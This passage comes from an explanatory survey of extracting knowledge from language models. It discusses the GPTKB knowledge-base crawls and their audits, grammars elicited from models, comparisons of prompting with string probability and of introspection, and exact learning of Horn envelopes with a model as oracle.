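Merging is needed because the model makes up its own relation names. GPT-4o-mini used 788,000 of them, including `instanceOf`, `isA` and `InstanceOf`. The software sorts the names by frequency. For each name *r*, it finds the more frequent name with the most similar embedding, and merges *r* into that name if the similarity is above a threshold:

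threshold(*r*) = 1.4 × log *f*(*r*) / log *f*<sub>max</sub>

Here *f*(*r*) is the number of times *r* occurs, and *f*<sub>max</sub> is the count for the most common name. The software then limits the threshold to between 0.75 and 0.95. If the most common name occurs 3 million times, a name with fewer than about 3,000 uses needs a similarity of 0.75, while one with more than about 25,000 needs 0.95. Rare names are therefore easier to merge. This step left 567,000 relations, and the same procedure reduced 103,000 class names to 4,715.

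Relations with similar names can have opposite meanings. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined GPTKB v1.5 in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* and found that the software had merged `founder` with `founder of`. The first relation links Apple to Steve Jobs, while the second links Steve Jobs to Apple. After the merge, the knowledge base can also contain the false claim that Apple founded Steve Jobs, even if GPT-4.1 made no mistake.

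### How the prompt shapes the result

GPTKB's prompt lets the model choose its own relations, and it has produced some that Wikidata doesn't have, such as `hobbies` (24,000 triples) and `art_style` (84,000). But this also means one idea can end up under several names, even after merging. GPTKB v1.5 lists 1,061,852 entities as "person" and another 138,840 as "human", so a query that uses only one of these words misses some people.

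The prompt suggests writing 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Hu and colleagues added these figures because the model otherwise returned similar numbers of triples for every subject, when they expected far more for Einstein than for most others. In the first GPTKB, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, and most of the rest are close to one of those numbers. The length of an entry therefore depends on the figures in the prompt as well as on the model's knowledge, and a fact may be missing because the model stopped after listing ten others.

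The model must also include at least one `instanceOf` triple for every named entity it recognises, for example (Munich, instanceOf, city). Without this requirement, it would be hard to count the people or films in the knowledge base. The requirement also makes `instanceOf` the most common relation, with about 6.6 million triples in v1.5. Well-known names are usually easy to classify, so these triples probably raise the overall accuracy slightly.

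Finally, the crawl expands only named entities, a restriction Hu and colleagues added because early attempts drifted into translations and facts about words. The crawler therefore never queries the model about prime numbers or photosynthesis, which aren't named entities. Ghosh and colleagues sorted 1,000 entities from v1.5 by field and put 60.0% in the humanities and 23.8% in the arts, but only 0.2% in science and 0.0% in mathematics. They took this as a sign of a serious gap in the model's knowledge, but a model with extensive knowledge of mathematics could produce the same percentages under this restriction.

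### How many of the triples are true?

To measure accuracy, Ghosh and colleagues sampled 100 triples and 100 entities from each layer of v1.5, except the seed's layer, from which they took everything. For each triple, they entered the subject and object into a search engine and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, use the top five snippets to classify the triple as true, plausible or false. Overall, 75% of the triples were true, or 80.5% including plausible ones.

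The 75% figure seems fairly reliable. Hu and colleagues checked 100 triples from v1.5 by hand and also found 75% correct. They marked 14% as incorrect, compared with 19.5% in their automatic check. They couldn't decide about the rest, mostly because parts of those triples made no sense.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 is less accurate than benchmarks suggest, citing its 90.2% score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But in a crawl, the model has to choose what to claim and supply the answer itself, so a model could score 90% on MMLU and 75% on a crawl without inconsistency.

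Ghosh and colleagues found no significant decline in accuracy from layer to layer of the v1.5 crawl, even though the subjects seem to have become more obscure, since the share of entities with a Wikidata entry fell. With 100 triples per layer, each layer's accuracy is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, so the audit could have missed a small decline. In the earlier crawl of GPT-4o-mini, quality did fall with depth. Web searches could confirm only about 70% of the entities in the tenth layer, and the model had invented some of the fictional characters and numbered them in sequence, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI".

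Ghosh and colleagues also compared seven subject areas. Locations had the highest share of true triples (75.7%), followed by people (74.2%). Business (68.9%) and sports (67.5%) did worse, perhaps because they involve more numbers and more facts that change. Politics had the largest share of false triples, 27.3%, and none in the "plausible" category. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the model mirrors polarised political debate. But 8 true and 3 false triples would give exactly these percentages, so the result may come from a very small sample.

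The researchers then drew random triples until they had 50 that they couldn't verify as correct. In 32 of these, the object was wrong but usually related to the right answer. For example, one triple gave William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, although he had represented the 17th. Another nine had subjects that were ambiguous, obscure or nonexistent.

The last nine had odd relations, which Ghosh and colleagues think merging probably caused. In one case, the relation `hasMethod` linked the television series *Connections* to its identifier in the film database IMDb. GPT-4.1 may well have labelled the identifier correctly before the software merged that label into another. If so, the accuracy figure includes some mistakes made by the software, not the model.

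### Marriages, duplicates and dates

Some errors can be found without an outside source, by checking the triples against each other. If Alice is married to Bob, then Bob is married to Alice, so a complete knowledge base would contain both triples. In the first GPTKB, only 8,000 of 318,000 `spouse` triples had their counterpart. In v1.5, the share rose to 16% for `spouse`, and it was 23% for `sibling`. Inverse relations, where two different names describe the same link from opposite ends, have the same problem. Of 61,000 triples in the first GPTKB that named a company's parent, only 6,000 had a matching `subsidiary` triple.

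Incomplete crawling explains only a small part of these gaps. The crawl may never have reached Bob, or Bob's list may have ended before it got to his marriage. But most of the gaps arise because the model often fails to produce a fact in reverse, a weakness known as the *reversal curse*. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages recorded in one direction and prompted GPT-4.1 for the missing direction. It gave the right spouse in 9 cases, gave no answer in 13 and made something up in the other 78.

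The made-up answers also matter for behavioural fidelity. An inspector who reads in GPTKB that Alice is married to Bob might expect the model to name Alice when asked about Bob's wife, but in this test it usually didn't. The reverse triple was already missing in all 100 cases, so they are harder than average and can't be used to estimate how often the model fails on marriages in general.

Duplicates are another problem. The first GPTKB had separate entries for "The Elbe River", "River Elbe", "Elbe River", "river Elbe" and "Elbe". Three of them gave the river's length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. In v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues used relations such as `alsoKnownAs` to find 124,000 entities that were other names for subjects already in the knowledge base. These are about 2% of all entities, which is a minimum because the count includes only duplicates that the model had listed as aliases.

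The opposite mistake occurs when two things share a name. In the musical *Hamilton*, the character Alexander Hamilton is married to the character Eliza. When the crawl reached her name, GPT-4.1 described the historical woman instead. Ghosh and colleagues found more than 4,000 family triples that crossed between fiction and reality this way.

Time is also a problem because a triple has no slot for the period in which it holds. McKinley died in 1901, so he could not be any district's *current* representative. The audit shows how recent the model's information is, though it doesn't measure how many dates are wrong. Ghosh and colleagues extracted 2.7 million dates from v1.5. More than three quarters were later than 1917, and the number per year peaked in 2020. It then fell sharply around June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends according to OpenAI. The knowledge base has 232 deaths dated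 2024, but very few from June onward.

Two much earlier years, 1753 and 1758, also stand out, a pattern that prepared test questions would probably have missed. Carl Linnaeus published the works that founded the modern naming of plants and animals in those years, and most of the triples with these dates give the year someone first described a species.

### Who is in the knowledge base?

Ghosh and colleagues compared the crawl with what ChatGPT said when asked about its own knowledge:

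| Question | ChatGPT's answer | Count in GPTKB v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How many individual people do you know? | None, strictly; perhaps "millions to billions" | 1,200,692 |
| More males or more females? | More males | 1.16 females for every male |
| More Chinese or more Canadian entities? | More Chinese | 3.29 Canadian for every Chinese |

The comparison is loose because the questions went to the ChatGPT website while the crawl called GPT-4.1 directly, so different models may have answered. It still illustrates how the two methods differ, since a chatbot has no list to count and can only estimate from general considerations. For instance, ChatGPT's stated reason was that China is better documented than Canada.

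The crawl's count of 1.2 million people includes duplicates and invented names. Its gender ratio is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on statements such as (Marie Curie, gender, female), which only about 22% of the people in v1.5 have. If the model generates these statements more often for women, the count will be skewed towards women even when most of the people are men. Something like this seems to have happened in the first GPTKB. Its `gender` triples included 15,000 women and 8,000 men, but when Hu and colleagues guessed gender from first names, they got 47% male and 37% female. So ChatGPT's answer of "more males", which Ghosh and colleagues mark as false, could be correct.

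Among politicians whose gender is stated in v1.5, there are 3.12 women for every man, although most real politicians are men. For actors the ratio is only 0.03, largely because the model lists women as "actress". The ratios for nurses (39.5) and software engineers (0.38) follow traditional stereotypes. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the overall tilt towards women to "selective gender debiasing", meaning that OpenAI trained the model to counteract bias in some areas but not others. That may be part of the explanation, but they also observe that the model tends to state personal attributes when they are relevant to someone's fame, which could produce much of the pattern without any debiasing.

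The nationality skew is larger and harder to explain away:

| Nationality | Share in GPTKB v1.5 | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| American | 31.5% | 4.3% |
| British | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| Indian | 3.6% | 18.2% |
| Chinese | about 1% | 17.6% |

World population is a rough basis for comparison, since the knowledge base includes people who died centuries ago. Ghosh and colleagues say the skew reflects the training text. The English-only prompts may also have contributed. In Giordano and Razniewski's small crawls, changing the prompt's language altered the results more than changing the seed did, so a crawl in Chinese might well find more Chinese people.

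### Crawling newer and other models

GPTKB and v1.5 identify an entity by its name alone, so the city of Munich and Steven Spielberg's film *Munich* share an entry. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) addresses this in GPTKB 2.0, built mainly from GPT-5.1. Every entity there has an ID number and a short description as well as a name. When a new triple mentions Munich, the software retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar names. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, compares their descriptions with the triple to check whether one matches. Given (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich), for example, it can rule out the city because the triple lists Munich as an actor's notable work. If no entity matches, the software creates an entry for the film with its own description, which it includes when it prompts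 GPT-5.1 for facts about the film.

This makes counting much more reliable. With names alone, the knowledge base would list 365 members of the eurozone, whereas GPTKB 2.0 lists 30. The correct number is 21, and the remaining excess comes partly from confusing countries with their governments.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
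| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| True, by automatic check | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Female and male entries | 15,000 and 8,000 | 196,000 and 168,000 | 34,000 and 70,000 |

The three checks behind the accuracy row differed, so the figures aren't a direct measure of progress. In the first, the judge classed 61% of triples as plausible and only 7% as false, so the low figure of 31% reflects missing evidence more than known errors. For GPTKB 2.0, the judge could read a description of each subject. When Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (*GPTKB 2.0*, 2026) withheld the descriptions, the share judged true dropped from 92.8% to 80.0%. The triples were no less accurate, but the judge couldn't always tell which "Munich" they were about. Since v1.5 has no descriptions, its 75.5% is more fairly compared with 80.0%.

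Accuracy also depends on how many triples a model returns. Before the main crawl, Hu and colleagues tried three models on 100 entities. The smallest, GPT-5-nano, was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.1 (86.5% of triples were true, versus 83.5%) but typically returned 8 triples per entity, compared with 47 for GPT-5.1. They chose GPT-5.1 because it covered much more.

GPTKB 2.0 has about twice as many men as women, a reversal of the earlier gender count. This could be due to a difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 or to the new procedure, and we can't determine which from the totals alone. But the nationality skew appears in all three crawls. GPTKB 2.0, for example, has 86,000 entries for the United States and 1,000 for China.

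All three GPTKB crawls used OpenAI models. Giordano and Razniewski compared six models from several developers in small crawls about Babylon, which were set to run until the software found no new names. The crawl with GPT-4.1-mini finished in about three hours and found some 1,700 entities. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b produced 960, and Meta's Llama 3.3 produced 737. With Llama 4 Scout, the crawl was still running after 96 hours and had reached 440,000 entities, many of them off topic or invented. Iraq's central bank, which opened in 1947, was one of the off-topic entities. The crawl with DeepSeek-R1 had reached 190,000 in the same time. Llama 4 Scout's knowledge of Babylon isn't 600 times as large as Llama 3.3's, so the size of a crawl can't be used to measure a model's knowledge.

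In a related project, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), models from three families wrote about 1.3 million whole encyclopedia articles instead of triples.

### What a crawl can and cannot settle

Razniewski and colleagues call a large knowledge base of this kind an *epistemic twin*. In *Epistemic Twins* (2026), they argue that the usual ways of studying a language model require knowing what to look for. This applies both to benchmarks, which cover only the questions their designers thought of, and to tracing an output back to particular weights. They propose writing down the model's factual beliefs as a large symbolic approximation that people can read and search without a hypothesis in mind.

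The spikes in 1753 and 1758 illustrate what this makes possible. But a crawl also reflects its designers' assumptions, since they choose to count only named entities and decide how many facts to suggest. "Twin" also implies a close match with the model's behaviour, but the accuracy checks only compare the triples with the web.

A triple in the raw output of a crawl does show that the model produced that claim in response to that prompt. After merging, even this needs checking, because the software may have changed the relation or attached the claim to the wrong entity. GPTKB 2.0's website shows the names and candidates behind each decision about an entity, so an inspector can look up, for instance, how "The Big Apple" came to be an alias of New York City.

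A missing triple is much weaker evidence of what the model knows. The crawl may have stopped before it reached the subject, or the model may have ended its list early. Results also vary by chance. When Giordano and Razniewski repeated an identical crawl about Babylon, only about a third of the entity names matched exactly between runs. GPT-4.1 also supplied 9 of the 100 missing spouses when asked for them, so at least those facts were already available to it.

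This can mislead anyone who loads the triples into Prolog. Without rules to derive more facts, Prolog answers "no" to a query about any fact that isn't among the triples, but that "no" means only that the crawl didn't collect the claim. Missing claims may be a bigger problem than wrong ones. In the sample of articles checked for *LLMPEDIA*, the models' main failure was "silence, not error". If an inspector finds nothing about a particular medicine in a crawl, the next step is to ask the model about it directly.

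## What comes out when the model is asked for a grammar?

Extracting a grammar from a language model can mean two things. Tarau writes down a conversation with the model in the notation of a definite clause grammar. Linguists have instead asked models to describe the rules of a language, such as English, and only this approach produces a grammar in the ordinary sense.

### A grammar of recorded conversations

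Tarau's program DeepQA, which is built on DeepLLM, starts from a single question. The language model answers it, proposes follow-up questions to its own answers, and answers those in turn, down to a depth that the user sets. The published example starts from a question about constructive negation, a technique in logic programming for working out what must be true if a condition is false. The software turned the resulting tree of questions and answers into a grammar that includes these lines:

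```
q0 --> q0_, a0_, q1.
q0 --> q0_, a1_, q2.
q1 --> q1_, a3_, q4.
q12 --> q12_, a38_.

q0_ --> ['Q: How constructive negation works in logic and
          constraint programming?'].
```

The first rule expands `q0` into the text of the opening question (`q0_`), the text of an answer (`a0_`) and `q1`, which continues with a follow-up question about a practical example. The second rule pairs the opening question with another answer and continues with `q2`, a follow-up question comparing constructive negation with classical negation. The rule for `q12` has no follow-up because that branch has reached the depth limit.

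The numbering suggests that every question got three answers, each leading to one follow-up question until the third level. That would give 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 questions (`q0` to `q12`) and 39 answers (`a0` to `a38`). With three possible answers at each of three levels, the grammar would generate 27 dialogues of three questions and three answers each. It can't generate more because the software detects follow-up questions that would lead back to earlier ones, whereas a grammar of English has to allow for endlessly many sentences.

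DeepQA's grammar treats each question or answer as one indivisible item, so a whole paragraph takes the place that a word like "dogs" would have in an ordinary grammar. The rules therefore contain nothing about English syntax, and they could have been the same if the model had answered in Chinese. The grammar can recognise a dialogue only if every text matches character for character.

The grammar shows an inspector which topics the model connects. In the example, constructive negation leads to practical problem-solving on one branch and to computational efficiency on another. A plain list of the dialogues would show the same connections, but a Prolog program can load the grammar and replay the dialogues.

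DeepQA lists the follow-up questions still unanswered at the depth limit and counts how often each came up across the tree. Tarau says that counts above 1 are unlikely with a large model such as GPT-4 and more common with a small one such as Vicuna 7B, which also gives shorter and less focused answers. He therefore suggests using DeepQA to assess a model quickly before committing to it.

He gives no figures for this, and a low count of repeats could be misleading. A model that keeps drifting to new topics, as Llama 4 Scout did in its runaway crawl about Babylon, won't repeat itself much. A high count is therefore probably better evidence of a weak model than a low count is of a strong one.

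### Asking for linguistic analysis

A rule about syntax would look more like this:

```
sentence --> noun_phrase(N), verb_phrase(N).
```

N stands for singular or plural. The subject and verb must have the same value of N, so the rule accepts "the dog barks" and rejects "the dog bark". Researchers who test whether models can state such rules have mostly asked for tree diagrams, rules about speech sounds or judgements about sentences rather than Prolog.

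Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large linguistic models*, call this *metalinguistic ability*, the ability to analyse language as well as use it. In a 2025 revision, they tested four models on 120 items that they had written themselves, so that the models couldn't have memorised the solutions. Three graduate students in linguistics graded the answers, and the majority decided. OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, did far better than the others:

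| Task | o1-preview | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw trees for the readings of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Draw a tree for a sentence with nested phrases | 87% | about 36% |
| Mark where a moved word came from | 93% | 20–27% |
| State where a sound rule applies in an invented language | 63% | under 14% |

One of the ambiguous sentences was "Eliza wanted her cast out," which can mean that Eliza wants a medical cast removed or that she wants a woman expelled. All four models labeled it ambiguous, but every sentence in this test was ambiguous, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes. The trees were more informative. GPT-3.5 treated "her cast" as a noun phrase in both of its trees, which leaves out the second reading, while o1 separated the two readings correctly.

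In another task, the models had to add another layer of nesting to a sentence about the worldview expressed by "the prose Nietzsche wrote." o1 produced "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented." This is grammatical, though almost unreadable. It means that a philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote prose expressing an unprecedented worldview. Since such sentences are very rare in ordinary text, Beguš and colleagues take o1's success as evidence that it has learned grammatical structure beyond common word patterns.

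The test of sound rules used 30 invented languages of 40 words each. In one, consonants such as *f*, *s* and *z* double between vowels, as in *affo* and *amessi*. o1 stated this rule correctly. Llama 3.1 said the consonants double before any vowel, but the word list included *hao*, with a single *h* before a vowel. As with Dávila Quintero's table of reading decisions, all the evidence was in the prompt, so the answer doesn't reveal a rule the model already followed.

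o1-preview dates from September 2024, so stronger models may well score higher on these tasks. Studies of other languages have had mixed results. *LingGym* (2025) tested models on 18 languages using material from reference grammars and found some ability to apply abstract rules to sentences, although its budget didn't cover the largest models. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) covered over 2,600 languages with questions based on WALS, a database of grammatical features. The three recent models it tested had low accuracy overall and did better on languages with more digital resources. A grammar that a model writes from memory for a poorly documented language is therefore likely to be unreliable.

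A model may be able to use a grammar it can't recite. According to *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (2026), earlier studies found that adding information from reference grammars can improve machine translation for low-resource languages, although the models' understanding of the grammars may be limited.

### Comparing stated grammar with used grammar

A model may break a grammatical rule that it can state, or follow one that it can't state. To find out which grammar a model actually uses, researchers can look at the probabilities it assigns to words. Multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it yields the probability of the whole sentence, known as its *string probability*. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

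log *P*(*S*) = log *P*(*w*<sub>1</sub>) + log *P*(*w*<sub>2</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>) + … + log *P*(*w*<sub>n</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>n−1</sub>)

A correct sentence about an obscure subject can be less probable than a common mistake, so a low probability alone doesn't mean a sentence is ungrammatical. Researchers therefore compare *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is" in place of "are". *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives a formal argument for this method. It treats a string's probability as depending on both its message and its grammaticality, so if two strings have nearly the same message, the difference in probability mostly reflects grammar.

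In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared direct probability measurements with answers to prompts in six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. To test grammar, they used 735 minimal pairs from the SyntaxGym and BLiMP collections. For the direct measurements, they checked whether the grammatical sentence had the higher probability. When prompting, they asked the model either whether a single sentence was good English or which of two sentences was better.

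The direct method nearly always did best. The models' judgements improved when the prompt showed both sentences together. Across four tasks, the answers matched the probabilities less closely as the questions moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a grammatical rule. A rule missing from an elicited grammar may therefore be one that the model follows all the time.

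A preliminary test in Chinese was an exception. GPT-3.5 got about 80% of the pairs right when prompted and only 60% when scored by its probabilities. Hu and Levy suggest that the Chinese text in the prompt may have helped a model that OpenAI had optimised for English.

The advantage of probabilities over prompting also depends on model size. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) attributes part of the gap to the extra work of understanding and answering the question, which hides some of what smaller models know. In 2025, Song, Mahowald and Hu found that models with 70 billion or more parameters did slightly better when prompted than when assessed by their probabilities.

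### Does a model consult its own probabilities?

A model can answer questions about grammar well without drawing on the grammar it uses to write. For example, it may have learned what English speakers accept from discussions of grammar in its training text. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for a closer connection between models' answers and the grammar they write with. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 minimal pairs and eight prompts. In one prompt, they asked the model which sentence in a pair it was more likely to produce as a language model.

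Both methods were accurate, but they agreed only weakly with each other. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of around 0.25, where 0 means two methods agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agree. For example, if each method were right on 90% of the pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of the pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%.

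The main test compared models with each other. If model A consults its own probabilities when it judges a sentence, its judgements should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model B. Song and colleagues calculated how strongly A prefers one sentence when prompted (ΔMeta) and how far the two log probabilities differ (ΔDirect). They then looked for this pattern in the correlations:

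*r*(ΔMeta<sub>A</sub>, ΔDirect<sub>A</sub>) > *r*(ΔMeta<sub>A</sub>, ΔDirect<sub>B</sub>)

The OLMo family allowed an especially close comparison because it includes models trained on the same data in a different order. Across all the pairs, an OLMo model's judgements had an average correlation of 0.363 with its own probabilities and 0.362 with those of other OLMo models. On 294 harder pairs, the correlations were 0.134 and 0.145.

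This comparison alone could miss a real connection because the models are nearly identical. But on the harder pairs, switching to a model from an unrelated family lowered the correlation by only about 0.03, and that difference disappeared once Song and colleagues adjusted for how similar the models' probabilities were. A second experiment, on predicting the last word of a sentence, also found no special link between a model's answers and its own probabilities. A model's stated judgements therefore seem to reflect other models' grammar about as well as its own.

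Song and colleagues acknowledge that this is a null result and that larger, closed models might behave differently. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, asks whether string probability should count as the true measure of a model's grammar. He tested 17 newer models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on emphasis. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. He wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals and italics.

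Every model did better than chance when scored by which sentence it gave the higher probability. But the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when Pasternak showed them both sentences and asked which was better. He suggests that models rarely emphasise words without being asked, so both versions are improbable and comparing their probabilities is noisy. To test this, he replaced the usual markers with random ones, as in `$:#book#:$`. Accuracy fell under both methods, but proportionally more for probabilities, as his explanation predicts.

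Pasternak compares string probabilities to producing language and prompted judgements to understanding it, and argues that neither has to be the only true measure of what a model knows. On this view, weak agreement between the two doesn't make the judgements wrong, but a grammar based on those judgements may not predict well what the model will write.

### What a written grammar shows

A grammar that a model writes on request draws partly on the linguistics in its training data. The trees in the tests by Beguš and colleagues followed X-bar theory, a standard framework that the models must have learned from linguistic texts. But the test sentences were new, so o1 couldn't have copied its two trees for "Eliza wanted her cast out" from a textbook. It had to distinguish the two readings, which takes some competence in English. A general rule such as "verbs agree with their subjects" is weaker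 evidence of competence because a model can repeat it from its training data.

People don't learn to speak from written rules either. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can judge whether a sentence is grammatical. *Base models*, which have only been trained to predict text, show a similar gap. They assign different probabilities to good and bad sentences, but seem unable to judge the sentences when asked. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) adds that formal structures are tools that linguists developed, not explicit objects in speakers' minds. So a model could draw a correct tree without its network containing anything shaped like it.

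An inspector can still check whether a model follows a rule that it states. The inspector can use the agreement rule above to generate minimal pairs, giving the noun phrase and the verb phrase the same N in one sentence and different values in the other. If the model regularly assigns a higher probability to the matching version, its behaviour fits the rule, whether or not it learned the wording from a textbook. This test requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often restrict. OpenAI, for example, stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary words for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Without these probabilities, the inspector can have the model write many sentences and count how often it breaks the rule.

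## Can rules be inferred from the model's answers without asking for them?

An extractor can describe particular cases to a language model, record which ones the model accepts, and infer rules from those answers, much as TREPAN built its decision trees. This avoids two problems with other methods. A model asked to write a rule may be repeating a textbook, and when DeepLLM builds a rule from lists of phrases, the `:-` ("if") comes from the software rather than the model. Dana Angluin developed the theory behind this method in the 1980s, and a group in Norway applied it to language models in 2023.

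### Learning rules from yes-or-no answers

Angluin's framework, *exact learning*, has a learner and an oracle. Ozaki (2021), in *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies*, compares them to an engineer and an expert who knows a field but can't easily write it down as formal rules. A neural network can take the expert's place. The learner has two kinds of question:

- A *membership query* presents one case. The oracle answers yes if the target rules allow it and no if they don't.
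- An *equivalence query* presents all of the learner's rules so far, known as the *hypothesis*. If the hypothesis is right, the oracle answers yes. Otherwise it returns a *counterexample*, a case that the hypothesis and the target treat differently.

In 1992, Angluin, Frazier and Pitt published an algorithm that learns any set of Horn clauses without variables in this way. Suppose the oracle knows one rule about a street, `wet :- rain`, and the learner knows only that the relevant properties are rain, wet, cold and windy. A case is the set of properties that hold at some moment. The learner starts with no rules, so its hypothesis allows every case, and the run could go like this:

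| Counterexample | Oracle's verdict | New hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| {rain, cold} | not allowed | `false :- rain, cold.` |
| {rain, wet, cold} | allowed | `wet :- rain, cold.` |
| {rain, windy} | not allowed | `wet :- rain.` and `cold :- rain.` |
| {rain, wet} | allowed | `wet :- rain.` |

The learner always adopts the strongest rule that fits the cases so far, then weakens it when an allowed case contradicts it. The algorithm saves the most work in the third row. There, the learner takes the overlap of {rain, windy} and {rain, cold}, which is {rain}, and makes a membership query about it instead of adding a separate rule about wind. The oracle rejects {rain} too, so neither cold nor wind caused the rejections, and one rule about rain replaces the rule about rain and cold. (The new rule briefly includes `cold` as a conclusion because the only allowed case with rain so far was also cold.)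 The oracle answers yes to the next equivalence query.

According to *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov, 2018), the number of equivalence queries for a target with *m* rules and *n* properties grows at most in proportion to *mn*, and the number of membership queries at most in proportion to *m*²*n*. This takes far fewer queries than testing every case, since thirty properties can combine in over a billion ways.

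### Putting a language model in the oracle's place

*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) identifies three obstacles to using a language model as the oracle. The model can classify a case, but it can't compare a list of rules with its own behaviour and return a counterexample. It takes sentences as input, not sets of properties. Its behaviour is also unlikely to match any set of Horn clauses exactly.

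They used a template with gaps to turn each case into a sentence. The cases describe people using 26 properties: five periods of birth, nine places, ten occupations and two genders. For example, {after 1970, Africa, dancer, female} becomes "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer". The network fills the blank with a pronoun. If the pronoun is "She", which matches the gender in the case, the answer to the membership query is yes.

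For equivalence queries, they used random tests. The software generates a batch of cases, has the network classify them, and looks for one that the hypothesis classifies differently. If it finds none, it accepts the hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis is wrong on 1% of inputs. It passes one random test with probability 0.99, and it passes 300 independent tests with this probability:

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049

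A hypothesis that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 300 tests about 5% of the time. But the learner tries many hypotheses, and if 50 in a row were each wrong on 1% of inputs, the chance that at least one would pass is about 92%. The usual remedy is to make the batches of tests larger as the run goes on. Rare errors are also hard to catch, since a hypothesis that is wrong on one input in 10,000 passes 300 tests 97% of the time.

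The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. The 26 properties have 67 million combinations, but most describe impossible people, such as someone born on three continents. The 6 periods, 10 places and 11 occupations, counting "unknown" as an option, make only 660 different sentences. If the tests came from all 67 million combinations, and the impossible people counted as rejected, the hypothesis "nobody is possible" would be wrong on about 0.001% of them and would almost certainly pass. Borchmann and colleagues warn that useless hypotheses can pass in this way and propose a stricter measure of error. Blum and colleagues avoided the problem by generating only cases with at most one value for each attribute.

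### The Horn envelope

The third obstacle needs a little more theory. Horn clauses have a property that most rules lack: if they allow two cases, they also allow the overlap of those cases. Take the rule `q :- p`. If the overlap contains *p*, then both cases contain *p*. Both must then contain *q*, so the overlap contains *q* as well. The converse also holds, so any collection of cases that includes all of its own overlaps is exactly what some Horn program allows. (Logicians call the allowed cases *models* of the program, a use of the word that has nothing to do with language models.)

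We can therefore approximate any network by taking all the cases it accepts and adding every overlap between them until nothing new appears. The smallest Horn program that allows exactly this enlarged collection is the *Horn envelope*. It is the strongest set of Horn clauses that the network's behaviour implies. Every case the network accepts satisfies the envelope's rules, but the network may reject cases that the envelope allows.

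The envelope can omit every rule the network follows. For example, a hospital network might approve a discharge only if the patient has a relative at home (*a*) or a visiting nurse (*b*). It accepts the cases {*a*}, {*b*} and {*a*, *b*}, and rejects the empty case {}. The overlap of {*a*} and {*b*} is {}, so the recipe adds it. All four possible cases are now allowed, so the envelope contains no rules, even though the network follows "a or b" perfectly.

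The envelope captures prohibitions better. A network that rejects *a* and *b* together accepts {}, {*a*} and {*b*}. The intersection of any of these sets is also one of them, so the envelope contains the rule `false :- a, b`.

### An algorithm that always stops

The 1992 algorithm can run forever on a network that follows "a or b". When it receives {} as a counterexample, it adds rules to exclude the empty case. The accepted cases {*a*} and {*b*} then refute those rules one after another, which leaves an empty program, and {} is a counterexample again. Blum and colleagues prove this with a slightly larger example. Their own algorithm escapes the loop by keeping every accepted case it has seen. With random tests in place of equivalence queries, a run could go as follows:

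1. A test turns up the rejected case {}. The learner adds the strongest rule that excludes it, which forbids everything.
2. The network accepts {*a*}, so the learner weakens the rule to "*a* always holds".
3. The network accepts {*b*}, which refutes that rule too. The two accepted cases overlap in exactly {}, so no Horn clause can exclude {} without also excluding {*a*} or {*b*}.
4. The learner moves {} to a separate list and excludes it with a *quasi-Horn rule*, which may have several alternative conclusions. Here the rule is "a or b".

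In general, the quasi-Horn rule for a rejected case has everything in the case as its conditions and everything outside the case as alternative conclusions, so it excludes only that case. When the run ends, the algorithm returns the Horn clauses and discards the quasi-Horn rules, which in this example include the only rule the network has.

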